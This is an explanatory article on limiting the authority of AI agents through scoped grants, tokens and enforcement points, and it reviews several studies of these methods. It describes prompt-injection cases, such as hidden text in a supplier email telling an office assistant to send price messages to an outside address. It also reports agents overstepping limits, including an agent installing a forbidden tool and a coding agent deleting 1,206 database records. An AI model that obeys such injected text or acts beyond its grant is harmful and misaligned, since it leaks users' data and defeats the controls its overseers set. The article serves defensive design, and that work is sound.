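# Permissions and stopping points for AI agents: limiting authority to the task, separating reading from sending, and ending work on time

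## What gives an AI agent its authority

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it produces a final answer or something stops it. It performs ordinary computer operations, such as searching a mailbox, changing a file or placing an order, through accounts that belong to a person or a company. An agent's authority is everything those accounts let it read, change and send. Permissions determine which actions it can take, and stopping points determine when it must stop. Both matter more for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent picks its own steps and can keep doing so after its user has turned to something else. Agents also have a growing number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers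 created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

Suppose an AI office assistant has access to one employee's mailbox, which holds 4,000 messages, three of them containing quotes from suppliers. The employee asks it to read the three quotes and send one comparison to the finance manager. A current model can do this, but parts of the system that the employee never sees determine how much else the assistant could do along the way.

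### The parts of an agent system

The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model outputs a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Each available operation is a tool, a function with a name, a description and a set of arguments. The office assistant needs three tools: one to search mail, one to read a message and one to send a message.

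The harness is the software that runs the loop and calls the tools. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue that a model becomes an agent only when a harness surrounds it, and they cite a test of 50 coding tasks in which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Two of the eight components they distinguish restrict what the agent does. The sandbox is the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes that the agent's code can reach. The permission model determines which actions go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness refuses. Either can fail while the other works. A perfect sandbox would keep the office assistant away from the rest of the employee's computer but would not stop it from emailing the wrong person.

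The services that receive the agent's requests, here the company's mail provider, are outside the harness. A service accepts a request if it arrives with a suitable token, a digital credential that the service checks before acting. The harness usually keeps the token and attaches it to each request.

An agent can also start other agents. The office assistant might hand each quote to a sub-agent that extracts the prices. Information tends to get lost in this handover. Surapani and colleagues describe the first agent passing on a partial summary of the task, and the sub-agent then calling a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. Scheduled jobs are simpler than sub-agents but easier to forget. If the harness has scheduled a check for a late quote at nine tomorrow, the check will run even if nobody wants the comparison anymore.

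### One request, from the user's words to the mail service

The harness puts the employee's sentence into a prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the three tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs a call to the search tool with a query such as "quote". The harness turns that call into a request to the mail service and attaches the token. The service checks that the token is genuine and current and covers reading mail, then returns the matches. The harness adds them to the conversation and runs the model again. Three more rounds fetch the three messages. The model then outputs a call to the send tool, with the finance manager's address and the text of the comparison. The harness attaches the same token, and the service checks that it covers sending and sends the email. Finally, the model produces a closing reply with no tool call, and the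 loop ends.

The mail service received five requests, each consisting of a token, an operation and some arguments. None contained the employee's sentence. If the model's fifth output had named a different recipient, or if the agent had gone on to open the other 3,997 messages, the service would have run the same checks and reached the same result.

The agent can therefore do whatever its token covers, which the employee probably approved months earlier by clicking through a consent screen. The token usually comes from OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application asks for scopes, which are named bundles of operations. According to Google's Gmail documentation, the `gmail.modify` scope covers reading, composing and sending mail, and excludes little beyond immediate permanent deletion. A more careful developer could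 ask for `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` instead. The agent could still read all 4,000 messages and send mail to any address, because neither scope can be restricted to particular messages or recipients. Google offers narrower scopes for add-ons that work while a person is using them, but these don't help an assistant that works unattended.

The consent can also outlast the task. Along with short-lived access tokens, the application can receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's rules, a refresh token with Gmail scopes stops working when the user revokes it or changes the password, or after six months without use, among other causes. The summary doesn't list the end of a task as a cause, so an assistant that does one job a week could keep its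 access for years.

Many such credentials are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, specify that anyone who has a bearer token can use it without further proof of identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for safer agent credentials, describes what agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Ambient here means that the authority applies to every action without anyone choosing it for that action.

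In the baseline case, the office assistant has a standing credential that lets it read all 4,000 messages and send to anyone, but its job requires only three messages and one recipient.

### What a written instruction does

The easiest fix is to add a line to the prompt telling the agent to read only the three quotes and write only to the finance manager. Developers often give agents instructions this way. *FAVA* (2026) examined open-source projects with instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% had rules about the order of steps, such as running the tests before committing code. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context that the model can see, "not an enforced permission rule". A mandatory check has to run where the model's output cannot override it.

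Instructions change what agents do, but not reliably. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent arranges care for a patient and must have the patient's consent before it shares records. A guidance document explained when the agent needed consent. Permission violations occurred in 29% of the runs in which the agent had read the document and 39% of the runs in which it had not. The agents chose whether to open it, so the gap may partly come from other differences between the runs in which they did and those in which they didn't. In one case, the patient agreed to contact with a primary care office, and the agent cited that consent to book an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that the patient had never authorised.

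*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, reports a wider spread. Agents took an unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where no rule in the prompt opposed it and in 12.9% of trials where the prompt explicitly forbade it. One scenario, about deleting backups, accounted for most of the violations in the second group, and the rate without it was 4.6%. The two groups used different scenarios, so the difference between their rates does not measure the effect of a prohibition, and neither rate should be applied to everyday email. By contrast, any attempt to send mail with a token that lacks the send scope will fail, barring a bug in the mail service.

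Two incidents show how an agent can break a rule it has been given. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose user told it not to go ahead with installing a particular tool. The agent acknowledged the message, but later installed the tool after forwarded material, sent without hostile intent, made a more general instruction to "be resourceful" more prominent. The paper recommends encoding prohibitions as rules that a machine enforces. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts how an entrepreneur using a coding agent from the company Replit wrote key limits in capital letters, and how the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth day. Huang argues that people express what they want as tasks, while systems define what an agent may do as operations, so a series of individually acceptable operations can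 produce a result nobody authorised. That seems right, and the deletion also went through because the agent's access to the database included deletion.

### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

When the mail service accepted the fifth request, it correctly performed two checks that are easy to confuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. The service authenticated the request by establishing that the token was genuine and belonged to this employee's account. It found the request authorised because the token's scope covered sending. Both checks would have given the same results for an email to a competitor.

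Systems often treat authentication as if it were authorisation. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. According to *AI Identity* (2026), one of the protocol's weaknesses is that an agent that has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. If the office's server also offers a tool that edits the supplier database, the assistant can use that too. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the list of available tools, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to invoke. They call this authorisation a grant, meaning a delegation of part of the user's authority to the agent for a task, under stated conditions. The baseline assistant has a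 token but no such grant, since no part of the system records what the employee meant to permit.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from a mistake, because a program can only harm what it can reach. They added that when something does go wrong, investigators have fewer programs to examine. For the office assistant, the smallest set is permission to read three messages and send one email to one address.

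An agent makes the principle harder to apply than it was in 1975. Nobody has told the assistant which three of the 4,000 messages are the quotes, so it has to search for them. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task, so the initial permissions have to let the agent find what it needs while still limiting what it can do afterward. There are methods for deriving a workable list of permissions from a request, but they are imperfect.

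### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Excess authority is dangerous even in a program that works as its developers intended. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a classic example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

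Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. A deputy in this position can do something for one party that only the other had the right to do. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only to a file for which the customer could supply a capability, and this customer had none for the billing file.

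The office assistant is a deputy too. It has the employee's authority over the mailbox and processes text written by outsiders. Suppose one supplier's quote includes white text on a white background telling the assistant to send an outside address every message that mentions a price. The harness places that email in the same prompt as the employee's request. If the model then calls the send tool with those messages, the harness attaches the employee's token and the service accepts the call. This is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent processes takes effect as an instruction. A mailbox is an obvious route for it because anyone who knows the address can put text there.

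A programmer could fix Hardy's deputy by finding each line of the compiler that wrote to a file and tying it to the right authority, but a language model has no such lines. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a database can keep commands apart from data because it processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Training and careful marking of outside content make attacks harder, but David C doubts that they will ever rule attacks out and calls the models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of every tool the agent can call. Under the baseline credential, a malicious supplier could then read its two rivals' quotes and 3,997 unrelated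 messages, and write to anyone in the employee's name. David C gives priority to safeguards in ordinary software, which limit what the system can do whatever the model produces.

### Five design questions

Anyone who sets out to replace the baseline has to answer these:

1. What may the agent do, and to which objects? "Read mail" is too broad an answer for three quotes, but the agent cannot find them without some kind of search.
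2. For how long? The job may take two minutes. Sub-agents and queued messages can outlive it, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a queued message may go out after a contact has changed or the user has withdrawn approval.
3. To whom may information go? The finance manager is the obvious recipient, but an outside service that converts the quotes into a table receives them as well. The right to read a document need not include the right to pass it on.
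4. What stops the work? The comparison may have gone out, the third quote may never have arrived, or the employee may have changed their mind. In the baseline, the loop usually ends because the model produced a reply without a tool call, which is a poor test of any of these.
5. What does the system record? If one supplier turns up with a rival's prices, someone will need to establish which request released them and under whose authority, preferably without keeping a second copy of the mailbox to do it.

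## Turning a request into a list of permitted actions

A colleague can act on the request "Read the three suppliers' quotes and send one comparison to the finance manager," but a mail service cannot use that sentence to check whether an agent's call is allowed. Some component first has to turn the request into a list of permitted actions.

One shortcut is to let the agent infer its limits from the user's request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four models on 286 tasks in a sandbox that did not block unauthorised actions. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In a typical case, a user asks which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. More reasoning effort barely reduced the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

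### What a grant contains

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading message 2,117. A grant gives one or more permissions, and for office work it needs five fields: the action, the object, the recipient, the quantity and the duration.

Ordinary OAuth scopes cover little more than the first field. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a scope authorises an operator, such as "transfer", but not its operands, such as "$100" and "to Bob". A user who wants to send Bob $100 has to allow transfers of any amount to anyone.

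Quantity is easy to forget. In a pilot test for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The second payment had the same action and resource as the first, so a grant without a count allowed it. For purchases, the quantity should include a sum of money as well as a count.

The grant also has to record whose task it is. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, a developer guide from a company that sells authorisation software, describes a design that records which agent carries out each task, which user started it and which tools the agent may call. The check on tools does not cover the user, so the application needs a separate check to stop an agent from running a task that somebody else started.

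### The grant for the supplier quotes

The office assistant's full grant might look like this. It applies to one task, one employee and one agent, and the system refuses any action the grant does not list.

| Action | Object | Recipient | Quantity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail, returning only sender, subject and date | Messages from the three suppliers' addresses in the past 30 days | The assistant | 5 searches | 30 minutes, or until the comparison goes out |
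| Read a message and its attachments | Messages that those searches returned | The assistant | 3 messages, one per supplier | The same |
| Send an email | A new message without attachments | The finance manager's address in the company directory | 1 message | The same |

The first row lets the assistant look for the quotes, but it can't see a message's contents until it opens that message. It can open only three, so if one supplier sent a corrected quote, the assistant will have to ask to open a fourth.

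A request to email "the finance manager" gives a job title, but the mail service requires an address. Auth0 describes the same problem with "the design channel", where the model's plan uses a name but the permission requires an identifier. It advises refusing and asking the user when a name can't be matched to an identifier, because falling back to a broader permission defeats the purpose of limiting permissions. The address should come from the company directory, not the mailbox, where any outsider can put a false one.

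Under this grant, the hidden instruction in a supplier's quote could not get a rival's quote sent to the supplier. It could still distort the comparison, since no row governs whether the prices in the comparison are right. Gmail's scopes cannot express any of the three rows in full, so other software has to check them.

Correct permissions of this general kind do help. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking jobs with planted attacks. Attacks registered 58.3 percentage points less often under task-specific permissions than under broad ones in one experimental design, and 33.3 points less often in another. But the researchers wrote those permissions themselves from clean copies of the tasks, while a deployed system has to produce them from whatever the user types.

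### Templates and role ceilings

Any method of producing a grant can over-grant, by giving a permission the task does not need, or under-grant, by withholding one it does. Parkinson and colleagues give an everyday example of an over-grant. A coding assistant has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. With the older type of GitHub access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer today, but people issue the broad one because tomorrow's task may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access.

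The most predictable method is a template. One person writes the table above for the task type "compare quotes", a second person reviews it, and only the suppliers and the recipient are filled in for each new request. Surapani and colleagues describe this as giving up flexibility for verifiability. A model can fill in the details. In *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, website developers write the policies, and a language model selects and completes the ones that fit the user's task, with accuracy above 94%. The model can still pick the wrong policy, but only from a list that people wrote. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) uses a stricter version that recognises two forms of request and returns an empty list of permissions for any other text. It let through all 73 authorised runs, but the paper acknowledges that this is little evidence of how it would handle free-form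 requests.

In a study of 113 people without software backgrounds, Yan (2026) found that having users write the rules themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having them approve each action (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

A role ceiling is cruder than a template. It is a lookup table of the maximum permissions an agent in each department may ever hold. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, notes that an engineering agent gets the same ceiling whether it is summarising a short text file or debugging an outage. Ceilings are also hard to set correctly in advance. Noyan had a language model write 600 plausible requests for a fictional company with six departments, and 46 of them needed something outside the department's ceiling. Three departments, for instance, had no permission to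 read email. After changes to the ceilings and the company policy, only three requests still exceeded their ceilings. Most of the changes widened the ceilings, so a ceiling that fits real work will allow a good deal more than any single task needs.

### Asking a language model which permissions fit

A language model can judge requests that no template covers. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) put this judgement in the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. A trusted proxy passes the user's original words to the server. When the agent asks for access to tools, a model on the server decides whether each one suits the task, and the server issues a token only for those that do.

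To test this, they generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools, then mixed requests for the right tools with requests for wrong ones. Accuracy was 0.96 for tasks with one tool and 0.72 for tasks with three. Most of the decline came from the model refusing tools that the task needed. In the three-tool tasks, it approved only 57% of them.

A task fails if the server refuses any one of its tools, so these errors compound. If the three judgements were independent, the server would allow all three tools in about 19% of cases (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57). That is close to the 22% implied by the under-granting rate of 0.78 that El Helou and colleagues found when they combined the judgements.

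The supplier comparison needs three tools. A search tool judged on its own may not look like part of sending a comparison. The model did better on a second dataset, where tasks mostly spelled out their steps, approving 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But judging each tool in isolation is a weakness of the design. Auth0 suggests asking the model once, before work starts, which of the available tools the request needs. That seems better for a task with several steps, though Auth0's guide includes no measurements.

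### A trained classifier

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It tests a classifier trained only to predict which permissions a request needs. The paper uses the same 600 requests, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading email, sending external email and reading the database. A language model assigned the labels, and a human reviewer who independently labelled 60 of the requests agreed closely with it. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The classifier has 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor.

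Noyan measures exposure by giving each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent that holds all 15 permissions has an exposure of 31. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of that weight on average, while ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4%.

That is a large improvement, but the measure counts every removed permission as a gain, even one the task needs. A system that granted no permissions would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%, and the ceiling added 0.2 points only by removing a permission the task required in each of two requests.

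At the recommended setting, the classifier denied 21% of tasks at least one permission they needed, and the combined system did so for 23%. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for deployment must deny needed permissions to fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions, and neither did Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that Noyan tried on the same requests. At comparable settings, Haiku denied 11% of tasks a permission they needed but gave 42% a permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

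Reading the database, reading email and reading the internal wiki made up 58% of the over-grants. When over-grants were weighted by risk, reading the database and sending external email accounted for 51%. Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the model, because "read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive data, and no classifier can separate two things that share one label. In an experiment that supports this, a fixed list of allowed recipients replaced the classifier's prediction about external email. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks denied at least one permission fell from 21% to 18%. The under-grants had no similar remedy because they were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions.

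The same criticism applies to the headline figure, because none of the 15 permissions restricts which messages the agent may read or how many it may send. Even a perfect classifier would let the office assistant read the whole mailbox. It could narrow the list of tools, but something else would have to limit the objects, recipients and quantities.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

For each permission, the classifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose that for the supplier comparison it gives 0.95 to reading email, 0.7 to sending email and 0.55 to reading the database, because prices are often stored in databases. A strict system that requires 0.8 for every permission grants only the first, so the assistant can read the quotes and write the comparison but cannot send it. A lenient system that requires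 0.5 for high-risk permissions, and less for the others, grants all three. The assistant can then send the comparison, but it also has access to the company database, which it doesn't need.

Noyan tested both settings. Per 100 requests, the strict setting denied at least one permission to 27 tasks and granted unneeded permissions with a total risk weight of 42 points. The lenient setting, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for high, medium and low risk, denied at least one permission to 16 tasks and granted unneeded permissions totaling 97 points. The lenient setting therefore lets 11 more tasks through but adds 55 points of unneeded risk weight. That is 5 points for each additional task, or roughly one unneeded high-risk permission plus one unneeded medium-risk permission.

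Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a denial disrupts the work. The strict setting is clearly better if the employee is at the desk and can add the missing permission in a few seconds, but if the job runs overnight, a denial may mean that the comparison isn't ready in the morning. Frequent denials also train people to approve whatever request appears, so the agent again ends up with permissions it doesn't need.

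Thresholds that rise with risk improve the trade-off. The setting Noyan recommends requires 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium and 0.4 for low. Compared with a flat 0.8, it lets 6 more tasks per 100 succeed in exchange for 11 extra points, or less than 2 points per task. With only 100 test requests, these differences come from a handful of cases.

### PAuth: each server works out the call it should receive

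The methods so far produce a list of tools or scopes. PAuth, a system proposed by Sharma and colleagues, also covers the arguments of each call by having every service derive its own expectation from the user's words. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay off a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if that balance exceeds $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task digitally, and the agent forwards it to both banks. The agent cannot alter the text without breaking the signature.
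2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model sees only the task and the descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious web page or email cannot reach it. If its program still breaks the rules of the restricted language after two retries, the bank authorises nothing.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to a slice, which is a description of the one call that this bank should expect and the conditions for it. Chase's slice is a transfer from the user to Citi of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, provided that the balance is over $1,000.
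4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that ties the value to the operation that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the amount requested. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another payee, Chase would have put the question to the user.

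The envelope establishes where an argument's value came from and how it was obtained. Without it, Chase would have to trust the agent's claim that the balance was $1,200. Only the second step uses a language model. It runs once per task and cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on the benchmark, depending on the model.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount, swapping a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. When the task text was fully specified, it authorised all 100 tasks without prompting the user. With the original wording, it authorised 71. The other 29 left out details or referred to information elsewhere. One of them, "Please check and update my rent payment", went through only after the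 researchers specified which payment to change and the new amount of $1,200. The 634 calls tested the matching thoroughly, but they didn't test whether the banks' models could be made to mistranslate a task.

Provenance works well for the first half of the supplier comparison. A mail server could accept a read request only for a message listed in its own signed search result, which is the second row of the grant. Sending is harder because the assistant writes the comparison itself, and PAuth represents any model-written text as a placeholder that no actual value can match. The server would therefore ask the employee to approve the email even though the recipient was right. That is tolerable, and perhaps desirable, for one email a day.

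Adoption is a larger obstacle, because each service has to run the derivation, or a company has to run a trusted proxy in front of services that don't. Every participating service can also read the task text. PAuth relies on the services to keep sessions apart. Sharma and colleagues note that an agent could otherwise replay an authorised call from another session.

### Requests with no definite minimum

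A common objection is that people don't say precisely what they want, so no smallest set of permissions exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't say whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The problem persists even once the operations are specified. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, where an operation may accept any of several scopes and the developer chooses one. Two scopes can each be sufficient even though neither contains the other, so someone has to decide which scope's excess permissions matter less.

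Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants more authority than the task needs even when the request is as clear as "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob." They are right about that, but 29 of their 100 tasks needed rewording or a prompt, so a working system has to deal with both problems. They suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

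Another reply is to start with little authority and extend it as needed. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent begin with a low baseline and temporarily borrow more authority, within an envelope its owner has set in advance. (This envelope is unrelated to PAuth's signed records.) They have not yet tested the scheme. *Progent* (2025) offers some evidence for the general approach. It writes a policy from the user's first request and sends later expansions to an approver. When the approver was a person, no attack succeeded in its AgentDojo tests. Extending authority also handles tasks that grow. For example, an agent debugging a fault may not know that it needs the source code until it reads the fault report.

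Waiting for the agent to ask about unclear limits is less promising than setting them beforehand. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that they seldom asked for clarification of unclear constraints. It recommends stating in advance which data sources the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a grant can be far better than the standing credential without being the unique minimum. The employee's request does not determine whether the search should go back 30 days or 60, but either limit keeps the assistant out of nearly all of the 4,000 messages.

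### Requests that an attacker has altered

The other main objection is that a system that derives permissions from text will derive bad ones if the text is bad. Surapani and colleagues describe designs in which a model writes the policy that governs it as circular, because an attacker who manipulates the prompt can get the authorisation step itself to grant the extra authority.

The usual solution is to have a separate component write the list of permitted actions before the agent reads anything else, and to show that component only what the user typed. This works well for the office assistant because the harness fixes the list before the first search, so hidden text in a supplier's quote arrives too late to change it.

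Long sessions make it harder to know what the user typed. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, many harnesses replace the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that the summary mixes words from the user, from tools and from attackers, and the harness then presents all of it as the user's. The paper proves a limit on what any authoriser can do if it has only this text to go on. Let p_L be the chance that it honours a legitimate record of the user's wishes, and p_A the chance that it honours a forged one. Then

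p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far legitimate and forged records differ as texts, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for no overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the authoriser honours 95% of legitimate records, it must also honour at least 85% of the forgeries. A better prompt or a stronger model cannot get around this, because both work on the same text. The remedy is to keep the user's original messages separately and derive permissions only from those, while the agent goes on reading the summary.

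Users also make outside text part of their instructions, as in "Send the report to the third address in my contacts file." PAuth lets the agent replace the reference with the actual address, highlighted, and has the user sign the new wording. If an attacker has edited the file, the only protection left is the user noticing that the address is wrong.

In Noyan's design, a classifier deceived by a poisoned request can grant at most what the role ceiling allows, minus certain prohibited combinations, such as reading the database while sending external email. This limit seems loose in Noyan's measurements, where the ceilings remove only 27.9% of the weighted exposure. The prohibitions cut a further 11.5% to 13.6% from the ceilings of three departments and nothing from the other three. When the system applied the prohibitions to the bare ceilings, they blocked between 6% and 31% of the first three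 departments' legitimate tasks. All 600 requests were honest, so nobody has measured how often an attacker could deceive the classifier. A reviewed template gives a tighter limit because an attacker can at most trigger the wrong template or fill in a wrong value, and a check against the company directory would catch an outside recipient.

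## Checking every action outside the model

A grant limits an agent only if some component, called the enforcement point, checks each action and blocks any that the grant doesn't cover. The enforcement point has to be ordinary software outside the model because models sometimes break written instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) proposes putting all the limits in a single policy file so that people can test and audit them.

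Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement to check every access. Zhou and Zhang note that agents make this harder, because a single action may have effects in several tools, sub-agents and outside services.

### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the enforcement point and find the same trade-off throughout. Moving the check away from the model and closer to the service gives it more control over what reaches the service but less information about the task. For the office assistant, the main candidates are the harness, a tool gateway and the mail service.

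The harness holds the employee's request, the earlier steps and the text of the quotes, so a check there can show that an outside address came from a supplier's email and not from the employee. But the check covers only calls that pass through the harness, so it won't run if the agent writes a script that contacts the mail service directly or if a sub-agent runs in other software.

A tool gateway is a separate server between the harness and the services. It can compare the action, object and recipient of every call with the grant, but it receives the conversation only if the harness passes it on. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing a planted request to email salary information to an outside address. The gateway receives a call with a valid token and an external recipient. Without more context, it has to either refuse all external email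 or let this message through.

A gateway is also useless if the agent can bypass it. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for a gateway to MCP servers, the servers accept connections only from the gateway's authenticated identity. The gateway can hold the service credentials too, so the agent has none to leak. A tool must itself use only system facilities that check permissions, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out. Otherwise, a file converter authorized for one folder could open any file on the computer.

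The mail service makes the last check, and nothing in the agent's software can bypass it. The service usually has less information than the earlier checks, often only the identity of whoever holds the token. It may also have no way to set a limit such as "one recipient", as Gmail's scopes showed.

These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to use all three. For the office assistant, the gateway should enforce the rows of the grant, the mail service should get the narrowest scopes it supports, and the harness should add checks that depend on where a value came from. The check itself takes little time. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that runs six checks per action. On an idle machine, 99% of its decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less, not counting network delays.

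### What a scoped token contains

The enforcement point can look up the grant in its own records or read it from the token. Many systems use a JSON Web Token, or JWT, which contains a set of named fields, called claims, and a digital signature over them. The signature lets a service detect any change to the claims without contacting the issuer. For the email to the finance manager, a broad token and a scoped one might contain the following:

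| Claim | Broad token | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Service that should accept it | Mail gateway | Mail gateway |
| User | The employee | The employee |
| Task | Supplier comparison | Supplier comparison |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Action | No restriction | Send an email |
| Resource | No restriction | The finance manager's address |

The broad token has a valid signature, expires soon and identifies the task, but it still allows every action on every message because a task label restricts actions only if the service ties it to a list of allowed ones.

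Both are bearer tokens, so a thief could use either one. The DPoP standard binds a token to its holder. The harness keeps a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. With each request, the harness sends a signed proof that covers the request method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested a DPoP implementation on eight cases, including a stolen token without its key, a replayed proof and a changed address. The implementation handled all eight correctly.

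DPoP does not cover the request body, where a mail service typically expects the recipient and the text. It also does not help when the model has followed a planted instruction, because the harness holds the right key and signs the harmful request like any other. Holder binding protects against token theft, so the action and resource claims are still needed to limit what the legitimate holder can do.

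### The same request under four kinds of authorisation

Hagverdiyev's October 2026 experiment, the main study in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures the effect of those two claims. Models behave differently from run to run, so if an agent deletes a file under one token and only reads it under another, the difference may come from the model and not from the tokens. Hagverdiyev therefore took one request from the model and submitted it unchanged under each kind of authorisation, a method the paper calls paired replay.

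The experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, the model fetched some content for a user's task, and the content included an attacker's instruction. The model's next request was the one that Hagverdiyev froze. The test service returned to the same starting state before each replay. The four conditions were:

- a broad bearer token
- a scoped JWT
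- a scoped token with DPoP
- a scoped token whose claims went to Open Policy Agent, a separate program that returns a decision on each request

Five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters went through every scenario ten times.

Under the broad token, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B, 10.4% for Mistral 7B, and between 35.5% and 37.8% for Gemma 3 4B and two Llama models. Under each of the three scoped conditions, the service carried out no harmful actions and refused no tool requests that the task permitted.

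The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times, and 1,649 of those actions succeeded with the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, so they don't count as actions a scoped token prevented. The scoped tokens did not make the models harder to manipulate, since all four conditions received the same 2,054 out-of-task requests.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. A service that correctly enforces a list of permitted actions will refuse anything that isn't on it. The researcher also wrote the permissions, as in the paper's AgentDojo test, and a count of zero in constructed scenarios doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. The test does show that when a model fails, the service can still refuse to carry out the resulting action.

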